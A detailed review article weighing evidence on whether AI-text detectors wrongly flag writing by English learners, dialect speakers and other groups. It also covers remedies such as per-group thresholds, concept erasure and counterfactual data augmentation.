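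Training data may explain the difference. Epoch AI reports that Pangram uses repeated "hard-negative mining", finding human texts that a classifier tends to flag and training it on them. Smirnov trained detectors mostly on informal human answers and found that adding labeled formal writing helped. Pangram may still be somewhat sensitive to predictable text, since the company warned that version 3.3 was more prone to false positives on technical manuals, lists and templated writing.

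Desai and colleagues also tested a newer kind of detector, a leading chatbot prompted to identify who wrote the text. This worked badly until recently. On a smaller sample, GPT-4o from 2024 was right about the prose 55 percent of the time, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon matched Pangram in catching machine text and wrongly flagged one of the 9,687 human texts. It also flagged 0.5 percent of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classified as human, but nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles.

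It is unclear whether these chatbots rely on typicality. They give reasons for their verdicts, but those reasons may not determine the verdicts. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes cited a date from before chatbots existed as proof that a human wrote the text. Yet when the researchers changed every year in 190 dated texts to 2026, at most four of its verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they ran the same prompt twice.

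## Which writers are wrongly flagged, and how often?

The belief that AI-text detectors discriminate against people who write in a second language comes mainly from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*. In early 2023, a team at Stanford University ran seven widely used detectors on 88 essays by US eighth-graders and 91 essays from a Chinese educational forum, written for the TOEFL, an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3 percent of the TOEFL essays and 5.1 percent of the American essays as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 18 were flagged by all seven detectors and 89 by at least one.

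The team suspected limited vocabulary was the cause and tested this by having ChatGPT rewrite both sets of essays. When it enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell from about 61 to 12 percent. When it simplified the American essays to read as if a non-native speaker had written them, the share rose from about 5 to 57 percent.

The TOEFL result is more convincing than the result for the American essays. ChatGPT partly wrote the revised TOEFL essays, yet the detectors flagged far fewer of them than of the originals, so the richer vocabulary must have outweighed any traces of machine editing. In the American essays, simpler words and machine editing could both make a flag more likely, so part of the increase in flags may be correct detection.

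A gap of 56 percentage points is too large to be chance, even with so few essays. But the two groups also differed in age, country and essay topic, so the study can't show how much of the gap came from writing in a second language. For a closer comparison, the team measured the perplexity of 1,574 abstracts from an AI conference whose deadline fell before ChatGPT's release. Abstracts by authors based in non-English-speaking countries were more predictable (p = 0.035). This supports the vocabulary explanation, but it doesn't show how often a detector would have flagged their abstracts. Most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, and all the versions tested are now more than three years old.

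### Sixteen detectors and 41,743 school essays

In a study published in July 2026, Stowe and colleagues compared students within one country, using 41,743 persuasive essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. English-language learners (ELLs), students whom schools class as still learning English, wrote 10,664 of the essays.

Twelve of the 16 detectors gave essays by English-language learners (ELL) a higher average machine score than other essays, but only three of those gaps exceeded 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of the 12 effects that were both significant and large enough to count as meaningful, five concerned family income, four ELL status, two race and one gender. All four ELL effects disadvantaged learners.

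The table shows those four detectors and the three most accurate ones. A positive gap means the detector gave the disadvantaged group higher machine scores, and an asterisk marks effects that met both criteria.

| Detector | AUC | Gap for ELL essays | Gap for poorer students' essays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desklib | 0.994 | +0.001 | +0.007 |
| Glimpse | 0.948 | +0.047 | +0.036 |
| Binoculars | 0.907 | +0.010 | +0.059 |
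| BiScope (Essay) | 0.805 | +0.016* | -0.024* |
| Ghostbuster | 0.667 | +0.143* | +0.120* |
| DeTeCtive (MAGE) | 0.477 | +0.180* | +0.004 |
| Zippy | 0.262 | +0.135* | -0.048 |

Six of the 16 detectors had an AUC below 0.5, so they did worse than a coin toss at telling machine-written essays from human ones. Two of the four strong ELL effects come from this group. Reversing all of Zippy's scores would have made it more accurate, and it would then have favored ELL students. No school could sensibly use such a detector on essays like these, so its bias is weak evidence of the risk students face.

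Desklib, the most accurate detector, had almost no gap. Stowe and colleagues found that more accurate detectors generally showed less bias (a correlation of -0.49). The link is plausible but not firmly established, because with only 16 detectors the correlation just misses significance at the 5 percent level, and their measure of bias also includes the influence of text length and perplexity.

They also conclude that detectors are less likely to flag poorer students' essays, but the evidence is mixed. Of the five meaningful income effects, three favored poorer students and two went against them. All three favorable effects came from versions of one detector, BiScope. The three most accurate detectors all gave poorer students' essays slightly higher machine scores.

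### Race, and the human judges

ELL students who were not white fared worst. Seven detectors flagged at least some groups of them significantly more often than everyone else, while only one did so for white ELL students. But the collection has 9,443 essays by ELL students who were not white and 1,221 by white ELL students, and a gap of the same size is harder to detect in a smaller group. The sizes of the gaps are therefore more informative than the number of detectors. DeTeCtive (MAGE), the only detector with a significant result for both groups, had an error rate 10 points higher for white ELL boys from poorer families than for everyone else, and 15 to 16 points higher for ELL students who were not white. The racial difference was real for that detector, but smaller than the count of seven to one suggests.

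Most detectors were more likely to flag essays by Asian and Pacific Islander students, and less likely to flag those by Black students. The result for Black students is surprising because, in a 2023 survey cited in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026), twice as many Black teenagers as white or Latino ones said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI on an assignment. If both findings hold, detectors' error rates can't explain the difference in accusations, which may have more to do with whose work teachers choose to check and whom they believe.

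Stowe and colleagues also asked three experts to judge 800 texts, half of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts were right 45 to 53 percent of the time, which is about chance. They showed no significant bias, but none of them judged more than about 320 texts, so the experiment was too small to rule bias out. One expert called better-off students' essays machine-written 18 percentage points more often than poorer students' essays. This gap was as large as the largest ELL gap for any detector, yet it wasn't statistically significant.

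### Why did another study find a gap for Desklib?

*BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four detectors on 208,166 pairs of texts, each pairing a human original with a machine rewrite. In a table that covers only the human-written texts, it reports that the detector Desklib had a recall of 0.77 on essays by English language learners and 0.85 on essays by other students.

The detector Desklib appears to have wrongly flagged 23 percent of essays by English language learners, compared with 15 percent of essays by other students. These rates assume that recall, reported as 0.77 for the English language learners, is the share of human-written essays that Desklib correctly labeled as human. Recall normally means the share of machine-written texts that a detector catches, but that definition can't apply here because people wrote all the essays.

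A second table, on the machine rewrites, makes it possible to check this reading. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, the share of machine verdicts that are correct is

precision = TPR / (TPR + FPR)

Desklib caught 99 percent of the rewrites, so its precision should be 81 percent for ELL students (0.99 / (0.99 + 0.23)) and 87 percent for the others; the table gives 82 and 87 percent. For two other detectors, E5-small and ZipPy, the two tables conflict on which group did worse, so their ELL results are unreliable. The fourth detector, RADAR, wrongly flagged 37 percent of ELL students' essays and 35 percent of the others.

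Desklib's gap between learners and other writers was 8 percentage points in the study by Basu and colleagues and almost zero in the one by Stowe and colleagues, most likely because the studies used different thresholds. Basu and colleagues used the default, while Stowe and colleagues tuned theirs on similar essays until false positives and misses were about equally common. The precision and recall in the Stowe study imply an overall false positive rate of about 2.4 percent for Desklib. If learners were still about one and a half times as likely as other writers to be wrongly flagged at that threshold, the gap would be only about 1 point.

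That is still more than the 0.001 that Stowe and colleagues reported, so the threshold may not fully explain the difference. The essays also differed, since Basu and colleagues used only one of the three collections in the larger study. Desklib's results varied even within that collection. In a separate sample sorted by school grade, it wrongly flagged 1 to 11 percent of essays, depending on the grade. Stowe and colleagues also found a small but statistically significant effect against learners with Desklib, so the studies agree on its direction. A school that uses the detector's default settings should expect a result closer to the 8-point gap.

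Basu and colleagues found a larger disparity by race than by ELL status. Desklib wrongly flagged 35 percent of essays by American Indian and Alaska Native students, compared with 14 percent of those by white students. Only 184 essays came from the first group, but a 21-point gap is still hard to attribute to chance. Stowe and colleagues found no significant effect for these students with any detector, but warned that their sample was too small to rule one out.

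### Short messages, dialects and autistic writers

Basu and colleagues also tested detectors on tweets and text messages in several kinds of English. Desklib wrongly flagged 80 percent of those in African American English, 74 percent of those in Singlish (a Singaporean variety), and 65 percent of those in standard American English. ZipPy wrongly flagged no more than 2 percent in any variety, but it missed nearly all the machine-written ones.

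Most of this failure comes from the texts being short, since the detector also flags 65 percent of standard English messages, which makes it unusable for any dialect. The 15-point gap between African American and standard English may reflect dialect, but the messages came from different collections and could differ in other ways. The detector discussed in the previous section, which Smirnov tested, flagged only about 0.1 percent of African American English texts at a strict threshold. So not all detectors tend to mistake this dialect for machine writing, but people who check short posts with a detector at its default settings could well treat speakers of the dialect worse.

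Chambers and Kelley investigated complaints that detectors often flag autistic people's writing. They ran a detector that OpenAI released in 2019 on 59,947 Reddit posts, some from forums for autistic people and some from general forums with similar personal stories. It flagged 1.9 percent of the first group and 1.5 percent of the second. The detector flagged short posts more often, and posts in the autism forums were shorter. But when the researchers used only the first 300 words of longer posts, it still flagged 1.7 percent of those from the autism forums and 1.2 percent of those from the general forums.

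If all the posts were human-written, the detector wrongly flagged 5 more posts per 1,000 from the autism forums. Predictability can't explain the difference, because those posts had slightly higher perplexity. However, the forum is only a rough guide to who is autistic, and some later posts may have been machine-written. The detector is also obsolete, so the result is a reason to test current detectors but isn't evidence about how they behave.

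### Czech learners are less predictable

Limited vocabulary does not seem to make second-language writing look machine-written in every language. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 Czech essays by foreign learners with 450 by Czech schoolchildren. The learners' essays were harder to predict, with a typical perplexity of about 32, compared with about 24 for the children's. The same method gave the opposite result on the Stanford team's English essays, with about 12 for the TOEFL essays and 20 for the American ones.

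The researchers attribute this to the learners' mistakes, which made their texts less predictable and outweighed the effect of their small vocabulary. Czech's complicated word endings give learners more opportunities for mistakes. More advanced learners wrote more predictably than less advanced ones, as this explanation implies.

The researchers tested three detectors and found no systematic bias against learners. A simple classifier based on word counts wrongly flagged 8.7 percent of the learners' essays and 6.2 percent of the children's, a difference that wasn't significant. Plagramme, a commercial detector, wrongly flagged 2 percent of the learners' and 1 percent of the children's. But the researchers ran it on only 100 essays from each group, so the test could have missed a gap of several percentage points.

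The third detector, a fine-tuned classifier, flagged 47.6 percent of the learners' essays and 28.4 percent of the children's, but this apparent bias against learners came from a formatting difference. Among the study's collections, only the children's essays contained non-breaking spaces, which look like ordinary spaces but prevent a line break, and the detector treated them as a sign of human writing. When the researchers replaced them with ordinary spaces, the detector flagged 57.6 percent of the children's essays, a higher share than for the learners' essays.

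The researchers' own two detectors wrongly flagged student writing more often when it was more advanced. The word-count detector flagged 80 percent of thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the fine-tuned detector flagged 66 percent. The fine-tuned detector also flagged 90 percent of essays by proficient foreign learners and 62 percent of those by native speakers aged 16 to 18. But each of those groups had only 29 essays, and the difference wasn't significant after the researchers retrained the detector on texts with random characters added (76 versus 66 percent). The high rates fit the evidence that polished prose can look more machine-like than writing with many mistakes.

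Al Ali and colleagues also ran Plagramme on the Stanford team's essays. It flagged 23.1 percent of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. That is much better than the 48 percent flagged by the best detector in the original study, but the gap is still large. Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to how predictable the text was, so low perplexity can't explain the gap this time.

### The same writer under different conditions

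In any comparison of writers by language background, the groups may also differ in topic, genre or formatting. Park and colleagues avoided this problem by studying professional editing, which changed the language of each of their 135,389 documents but not the author or content.

Editing made some detectors flag more documents and others fewer. In the documents from before ChatGPT, it raised the share flagged by LastDE+ from 19.9 to 27.3 percent but cut the share flagged by MAGE by more than half. A researcher who pays for editing could therefore raise or lower their risk of a false accusation, depending on which detector a journal uses. The team considered the shifts large enough to matter in practice for only 7 of the 13 detectors. The study has no documents by native speakers, so it can't measure the gap between native and non-native authors. One member of the team works for the editing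 company that supplied the data.

Kirichenko (2026), in *Same Origin, Different Verdicts*, held the author constant in another way, by comparing texts that the same model wrote for the same task and changing only the wording of the instructions. Four families of models each wrote Russian texts for 45 tasks, with instructions that ranged from a neutral brief to a request to avoid typical signs of machine writing. Kirichenko scored the texts with four methods. The change in wording lowered the machine score on three of them and raised it on the fourth, which used a language model as the judge.

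That experiment changed the conditions for language models, so it doesn't show how much a strict assignment would affect a person's score. But it makes simple comparisons between groups harder to trust. Students in a timed exam and students writing at home work under different conditions, and two detectors could disagree about which group's writing looks more machine-like even if both groups wrote equally well.

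### Is a detector less accurate for learners?

*Who Writes What* (Li and Wan, 2025) used a better-matched set of essays. All 2,569 writers, mostly Asian learners of English, answered the same two questions, one about smoking in restaurants and one about part-time jobs. Twelve language models then answered the same questions while imitating each writer's sex, field of study, English level and language environment.

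The writer's level of English affected the accuracy of all ten detectors. Language environment, which separates native speakers from people who learned English as a second or foreign language, affected nine. Field of study affected five, and sex affected none. Li and Wan warn that detectors may therefore unfairly penalize some groups.

The study's accuracy measure can't show how often each group is wrongly flagged, because it combines wrongly flagged human essays with missed machine imitations. There were 12 imitations for every human essay, so human essays made up only 7.7 percent of the total. If a detector wrongly flagged every human essay by one group and none by another, but caught imitations of both equally often, its accuracy for the two groups would differ by only 7.7 points. The results depend mostly on how well detectors catch a model imitating a beginner or a native speaker.

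Unexpectedly, seven of the ten detectors were least accurate for native speakers. Binoculars, for example, was right 94.8 percent of the time for the least proficient learners and 89.8 percent for native speakers. Learners could still face false accusations, since a detector could be very good at catching imitations of learners while also flagging many real ones. Separate false positive rates for the human essays would settle this, though the rate for native speakers would be imprecise because the collection includes only 73 of them.

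### Is the bias gone from leading commercial detectors?

Some people now regard the 2023 finding as out of date. Chakrabarty, a researcher who studies AI's effects on literature, argued in November that the finding might have been true at the time but that repeating it in 2026 is "ludicrous" (*Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative?*, 2026). He wrote that he knew of no research showing racial bias in the best current detectors. He also wrote that Pangram and GPTZero, two leading commercial detectors, didn't exist in 2023. He was wrong about GPTZero, which was one of the seven detectors in the Stanford study.

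His main point is stronger than that mistake suggests. Stowe and colleagues found bias in publicly available research detectors, several of which hardly work. Their results don't show that the best commercial products have the same problem.

His argument that a racist detector would flag most or all books by African authors doesn't hold up, though. A detector that wrongly flagged 2 percent of books by African authors and 0.2 percent of books by others would flag African authors' books ten times as often, yet still pass nearly all of them. Detecting a gap like that takes thousands of texts.

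The makers' own tests are that large. GPTZero reported in November 2026 that version 5.0 flagged none of the 10,402 essays in PERSUADE 2.0, a public collection of US student writing, including 914 by English language learners. It also flagged none of the 91 TOEFL essays from the Stanford study, and none of the 13,461 texts of at least 300 words by non-native writers in five other collections.

Three companies have published false positive rates on the same three collections of learner writing, again for texts of at least 300 words:

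| Detector | Date of figures | Non-native writers | Native writers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPTZero 5.0 | November 2026 | 0 of 5,527 texts | 0 of 4,097 texts |
| Pangram | May 2026 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| Turnitin | October 2023 | 1.4% | 1.3% |

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have a true error rate above zero. By a common rule of thumb, if it makes no errors in n trials, the true rate is probably below 3/n. For the 5,527 non-native texts, this limit is about 0.05 percent, so GPTZero's result doesn't show that it is any safer than Pangram. The limit is 0.3 percent for the 914 ELL essays and 3.3 percent for the 91 TOEFL essays. If these limits also hold for ordinary schoolwork, the risk to learners is a small fraction of what it was in 2023.

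Turnitin's nearly equal rates apply only to longer texts. Chambers and Kelley report that the company found a significant gap between native and non-native writers in texts under its recommended minimum of 300 words. The figures in the table are therefore less reassuring for learners who submit short assignments.

### What independent tests add

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) audited Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.ai and an open-source detector based on RoBERTa, using 1,992 passages from six genres, including news, novels, résumés and product reviews. The open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78 percent of human text, depending on the type of passage. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5 percent or less without losing accuracy.

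GPTZero and Originality.ai had false positive rates of 1 percent or less on longer texts but performed poorly on very short ones, according to The Decoder's *Pangram achieves near perfect results in AI text detection tests, study reveals*. All three commercial detectors were less accurate on passages under 50 words, according to a summary by Chicago Booth, the business school at the researchers' university.

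The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* describes a smaller test, in which Epoch AI gave the same three commercial products 495 passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT's release. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8 percent. All three also caught at least 99.3 percent of machine texts written from simple prompts, but they did much worse when the model imitated a particular author.

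These tests confirm that the best products rarely flag human writing. They don't directly show how often learners are flagged, because they report results by genre, length or detector, not by the writer's background. If learners wrote 5 percent of the human texts in a test, their false positive rate could be as high as 10 percent even if the overall rate were 0.5 percent.

Most of the evidence that the leading detectors treat English learners fairly comes from the companies that sell the detectors. It is good evidence, because the samples are large and other researchers can rerun the tests on the same public essays. An independent test of Pangram, GPTZero and Turnitin that reported results by language background, race and length of text would be better, but there doesn't seem to be one yet.

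The evidence also does not cover every product on the market. Plagramme flagged nearly a quarter of the TOEFL essays, and The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* reports that other detectors misclassified every human text. In 2026, it is too broad to say either that AI detectors are biased against non-native writers or that they no longer are.

### Had the detectors seen the essays before?

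The companies' tests may also be weak because a developer could easily have trained a detector on the same essays later used to test it, even by accident. The Stanford team published its TOEFL essays online in 2023, and the large collections of student writing are public too.

GPTZero tested its detector on 10,402 essays from PERSUADE 2.0 that it had kept out of training. This suggests that it trained on the rest of the collection, in which students in the same grades responded to similar assignments. The result shows that the detector works on new essays of a familiar kind, which is easier than working on essays from a school absent from its training data.

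GPTZero doesn't describe the TOEFL essays or the five other collections as held out in the same way. Some overlap is likely, because two of those collections, ASAP 2.0 and ELLIPSE, build on PERSUADE. When Stowe and colleagues combined all three, they started with 55,905 essays and had 41,743 left after removing duplicates and essays with missing information about the student. An essay that GPTZero used for training as part of PERSUADE could therefore have reappeared in its test as part of ASAP 2.0.

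In Kirichenko's study, a classifier given only the source of each text, and nothing about its wording, separated human from machine texts perfectly in most of the tests (a median AUC of 1.0). A detector that has learned to recognize a well-known essay collection could get a perfect score in the same way, so high scores on familiar sources can be misleading.

GPTZero's results may still be correct. Training on learners' essays is a sensible way to make a detector fairer. The improvement will carry over to new students if the detector has learned how learners write, but not if it has learned to recognize particular essays or assignments. Plagramme's 21 false positives on the TOEFL essays and GPTZero's zero are consistent with both possibilities. Testing GPTZero with new essays on new topics, written under supervision and never published, would distinguish between them.

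### When learners use a chatbot to fix their English

These false positive rates are for people who wrote without AI. Many people who write in a second language now use a chatbot to correct their English, and they are much more likely to be flagged. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a test with letters to a dermatology journal by authors from the US and three Asian countries. After AI had polished the letters only for readability, detectors marked 75 to 85 percent of them as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background.

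In 2023, detectors were much less likely to flag a learner's essay after ChatGPT had been asked to improve its vocabulary, but they usually flagged these letters after even light polishing. The detectors treated both groups' polished letters alike, but the burden may still be unequal. Shue and colleagues found that letters from the three Asian countries were more likely to be flagged as AI-assisted in 2024 than in 2020, which suggests that some of these authors had started to use such help. A flag on a polished letter is correct if the journal bans all use of AI. If the journal allows help with language, the detector has flagged an author who did nothing wrong, and authors who need that help most are most likely to be in that position.

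## Can the bias be removed from detectors and fact-checking models?

The most direct remedy is to train a detector on more of the writing it wrongly flags. Pangram does this, and the method also worked for the fake news classifier that had mistaken ChatGPT's paraphrases of true stories for fakes.

Smirnov tested how much adding labeled essays reduces false flags by an AI-text detector based on the small model ELECTRA. The detector had to catch 90 percent of the text from generators it had not been trained on. At the threshold this required, it flagged 68 percent of formal essays by native speakers as AI-written. Adding labeled essays of that kind reduced the rate to 42 percent. Adding both formal essays and learners' essays reduced it to 50 percent, and the detector flagged 17 percent of the learners' essays. Adding only learners' essays raised the rate for formal essays to 72 percent.

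Extra data helps the writers it covers but can make things worse for others. Smirnov had more success with a simple classifier on top of an unmodified pre-trained model. A few dozen formal human texts corrected the classifier's bias without reducing its detection of text from unfamiliar generators, although the harm again shifted to groups that the new texts didn't cover. The main difficulty is therefore collecting text that is certain to be human from every kind of writer the detector will be used on.

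### Scores that allow for how people write

A detector can also correct for the fact that people often write predictable sentences too. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT do this indirectly, by comparing each word with the alternatives. Smirnov tried a more literal version, which trains a second language model on human writing only and subtracts its estimate:

score = log P(text | general model) − λ × log P(text | human-text model)

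With λ = 0, the score measures predictability alone. At the best value of λ, the AUC rose from 0.838 to 0.992 for telling machine text from New York Times articles, and from 0.805 to 0.907 for formal essays. The result depends on whose writing the second model learns from.

Reducing the bias may weaken detection. At the same false positive rate, Binoculars caught 15.9 percent of text from unfamiliar generators, while a classifier trained on labeled examples caught 96.6 percent. But Binoculars' developers reported that it caught over 90 percent at a very strict threshold, and Smirnov also describes a comparison in which a similar classifier did only as well as Binoculars. The size of the loss evidently depends on the generators and the threshold.

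### A separate threshold for each group

Instead of changing the scores, a school could change the threshold for one group. Suppose that two groups of students each hand in 900 honest essays and 100 machine-written ones, with these results:

| Threshold | Honest essays flagged, group A | Honest essays flagged, group B | Machine essays caught, group A | Machine essays caught, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
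| 0.5 | 9 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| 0.8 | 2 | 9 | 70 | 60 |

If the school keeps a threshold of 0.5 for group A and uses 0.8 for group B, both groups have a false positive rate of 1 percent. The school then flags 18 honest students instead of 99 and catches 150 machine-written essays instead of 180. A student in group B who cheats has a 40 percent chance of escaping detection, compared with 10 percent in group A. The school could equalize those chances by ignoring a third of group A's flags at random, but that would make the detector worse for group A without improving it for group B.

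One objection is that the school has to know which group each student belongs to. Schools often record which students are still learning English, but a social media platform rarely knows its users' first language. Researchers often lack this information too. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* (2025) used student essays from one institution but could not compare groups of students because the data contained no demographic labels.

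People can also lie about their group. If 30 of the 100 students in group A who used a chatbot claimed to belong to group B, the detector would catch 84 of the 100 instead of 90. Even if everyone made this claim, the result would only be the same as using the strict threshold for all students. Using the strict threshold for everyone is also the obvious alternative to group thresholds. It needs no information about anyone and wrongly flags only 11 students, but it catches 20 fewer machine-written essays than separate thresholds do.

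The most serious objection is that separate thresholds treat people differently by design. Two students whose essays both score 0.7 would get different verdicts because of their background. But the same score can be weaker evidence against one group than against the other. With a single threshold of 0.5, 91 percent of flags are correct in group A and 50 percent in group B. With separate thresholds, the figures are 91 and 87 percent. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue for treating people alike when they are equally likely to have done something wrong, which can support different thresholds for the raw score. Their argument doesn't support choosing thresholds just to equalize false positive rates, since that can mean accusing some people on weaker evidence than others.

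A school can also limit the harm without making false alarm rates equal across groups. Fauss and Choi (2025), in *A Fairness-Promoting Detection Objective With Applications in AI-Assisted Test Security*, propose a rule for detecting test fraud that caps the false alarm rate in every group. Unlike a requirement of equal rates, a school cannot meet this limit by wrongly accusing more people in the group that had fewer false alarms. They illustrated the rule with synthetic data, so it still needs testing on real exams.

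### Groups based on the text

*Group-Adaptive Threshold Optimization for Robust AI-Generated Text Detection* (Jung, Fuertes-Panizo and colleagues, 2025) presents FairOPT, a method that does not require asking about the writer. It sorts texts into 60 groups by length (three levels), formality (two), sentiment (two) and the personality type that a classifier infers from the writing (five).

FairOPT starts with the same threshold for every group, such as 0.5. It then tries a slightly higher and a slightly lower value and moves toward whichever gives the smaller loss:

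loss = −accuracy + κ × max(0, β − F1)

F1 combines precision and recall, β is the minimum acceptable F1, and κ sets the penalty for falling below it. The method uses fairness only to decide when to stop, by checking after each round whether the groups' results are close enough. Its adjustments target accuracy within each group, which often reduces the differences between groups but doesn't always.

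Jung and colleagues tested the method with nine detectors on 4,779 texts, half human and half machine-written. The gap in false positive rates between the worst and best groups fell from 94.7 to 43.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.8 to 63.4 percent, but random guessing would get 50 percent. One detector, E5LoRA, improved far more than average, and another, RADAR, became slightly less fair.

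A gap of 43 points is still very large, but part of it may be noise. The 60 groups have an average of about 40 human texts each. If every group had the same underlying false positive rate of 20 percent, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 29 points between the highest and lowest measured rates. Comparing fewer, larger groups would measure the remaining unfairness more precisely.

Grouping by features of the text avoids the problem of false claims about identity, but it doesn't guarantee that people are treated equally. FairOPT could equalize the rates for long and short texts and still flag more learners than native speakers within each category. Writers could also cheat by shortening an essay to qualify for a more lenient threshold.

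Setting thresholds by genre is less controversial. *READER* (2026) found that most existing detectors were more accurate with a separate threshold for each kind of text than with one threshold for all. It chose the thresholds that worked best on the test set itself, so both sets of accuracy figures are optimistic. Users can adjust thresholds like this without access to a detector's internals. For example, the method in *Group-Aware Threshold Adaptation for Fair Classification* needs only the model's scores, so it could work with a commercial product that reports them.

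### Removing predictability from the detector

Other remedies try to stop the detector from using the feature that causes the bias. Inside the detector, a text is a list of numbers, h, and one direction in the space of these lists, d, runs from surprising texts to predictable ones. Concept erasure removes a text's position along such a direction:

h′ = h − s × d, where s is the text's position along d

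Suppose the list has only two numbers and d = (1, 0). Removing the component along d turns both a formal essay at (5, 2) and a casual one at (1, 2) into (0, 2), so a classifier can no longer tell them apart by predictability. LEACE, a more refined method, changes the numbers as little as possible while ensuring that no linear formula can recover the unwanted feature.

Adversarial training takes place during fine-tuning. A second model is trained to predict the unwanted feature from the detector's internal representations, and the training procedure rewards the detector when those predictions fail. A simpler version penalizes the detector when its scores correlate with the text's predictability.

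Smirnov tested six families of such interventions on ELECTRA and two other small models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, with further tests on larger ones. These are some of the results:

| Intervention | Formal writing wrongly flagged | Detection of unfamiliar generators |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Erasing the direction after training | 5.5% → 4.7% | Held |
| LEACE | Up 10.7 points | Held |
| Training for consistency across generators | 4.6% → 4.0% | Held |
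| Penalty on correlation with predictability (RoBERTa) | 40% → 98% | Collapsed |
| Adversarial training (New York Times articles) | 21% → 32% | Collapsed |
| Erasing the direction during training (New York Times articles) | 0.2% → 2.5% | Held |

The rows use different thresholds and kinds of writing, so readers can't use the table to rank the methods. None of the methods solved the problem. Training for consistency helped a little with ELECTRA, but with RoBERTa, it reduced detection of text from unfamiliar generators from 87 to 10 percent at a 5 percent false positive rate. With DeBERTa, it reduced false positives on formal essays but raised them on New York Times articles from 34 to 77 percent.

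The correlation penalty failed because it addressed only differences within each collection of texts. Training with it made the scores of individual New York Times articles depend less on how predictable the articles were, but it also moved the average article from slightly on the human side of the threshold to clearly on the machine side, which made the detector more unfair to journalists as a group.

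Erasure can still help a particular detector. With false positives limited to 1 percent of New York Times articles, one public detector detected no machine text before erasure and 90.4 percent after. But on text from commercial generators from 2025, erasure reduced the share of machine text detected at a 1 percent false positive rate from 81.8 to 74.1 percent and increased the number of formal essays flagged.

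The same technique worked better on a separate task, in which a classifier was biased against African American English. It cut the false positive rate from 44.4 to 24.4 percent, while the AUC rose from 0.920 to 0.925. It probably worked better because dialect was largely irrelevant to that task. In AI-text detection, by contrast, predictability is also much of the evidence that a machine wrote the text.

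Combining detectors didn't avoid the problem either. Smirnov combined eight of them and set the threshold to catch 90 percent of machine text, but the combination flagged 19.8 percent of formal human writing as machine-written, compared with 7.6 percent for the best single detector. *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection* reports fewer false positives on academic writing with a different combination, so the result may depend on which detectors are combined and how.

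### A trade-off, but not a theorem

Smirnov concludes that no tested method removes the false positives on formal writing while still detecting text from unfamiliar generators. Similarly, in a comparison of 56 public detectors, those that treated formal writers more fairly were generally worse at catching text from unfamiliar generators, with a rank correlation of -0.85.

That figure probably overstates the relationship, because Smirnov left out 20 detectors that were weak on both measures. Omitting such cases creates a negative correlation even between unrelated qualities. If fairness and detection were independent and a researcher dropped every detector in the bottom half on both, the rest would have a rank correlation of about -0.33. The omission alone doesn't easily explain a correlation of -0.85, and it can't explain why no detector did well on both measures. But one came very close,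 with a detection score of 0.995 and a fairness score of 0.4955, against a cutoff of 0.5.

Part of the argument does have a mathematical proof. For any detector that judges a text only by its typicality:

TPR − FPR ≤ δ

Here the FPR is the share of formal human writing that the detector flags, and δ measures how much machine text and formal human writing differ in typicality, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If δ is 0.4, a detector that catches 90 percent of machine text must flag at least 50 percent of formal human writing, whatever threshold it uses.

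The proof doesn't settle what real detectors can achieve, because they can use other evidence. The broader claim is that any training method that stops a detector from using typicality will make it worse on unfamiliar generators. Smirnov says this is not a theorem, because proving it would require assuming the conclusion. Erasing the direction after training is a counterexample to the most general version of the claim, since it removes the dependence on typicality and preserves detection, although it doesn't make the detector fair.

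The pattern may also be weaker in larger models. A detector based on LLaMA-3-8B made its decisions along a direction almost unrelated to typicality. At its default threshold, it flagged 61 percent of New York Times articles as machine-written. Raising the threshold reduced this to 16 percent, and the detector still caught 90 percent of machine text. A badly chosen threshold therefore caused part of the problem for this kind of formal writing.

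A single detector could refute the claim if it caught, say, 90 percent of text from generators absent from its training data and flagged formal writers no more often than informal ones. The formal writing should also come from sources new to the detector, since Smirnov accepts that labeled formal writing can help. Pangram recently reported no false positives on 9,687 human texts. That result might qualify, but outsiders would need to know which generators and human texts the company had trained on. Even if the result depended on its training data, a school would still have a detector that rarely flags formal writing of that kind.

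### Training on both versions of a speaker

A speaker's gender isn't useful evidence about whether a claim is true, so a developer can try to remove its influence from a veracity classifier without losing information the classifier needs.

The usual method is counterfactual data augmentation, which *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018) describes as adding matched pairs to the training data. For every false claim by an "Assemblyman", the developer adds the same claim by an "Assemblywoman", also labeled false. In the political statements that Chalehchaleh and colleagues used, those with a female title were false more often than those with a male one. After swapping, each gender would have the same 562 statements, 46.4 percent of them false, so the title's gender would no longer help the classifier predict the label.

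Most of the evidence comes from related tasks:

- *Mitigating Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2019) reports that gender-swapped training greatly reduced the differences in error rates between male and female examples in hate speech detection.
- *Evaluating Gender Bias in Natural Language Inference* (2021) used it on models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, much as a fact-checking model decides whether evidence supports a claim. It reduced bias in BERT, an early language model, without making the model less accurate.
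- *Tracing Bias for Fairer Content-Based Misinformation Detection* (2025) changed demographic cues in the training data of misinformation classifiers and found that the resulting models were fairer. This is the most relevant of these studies.

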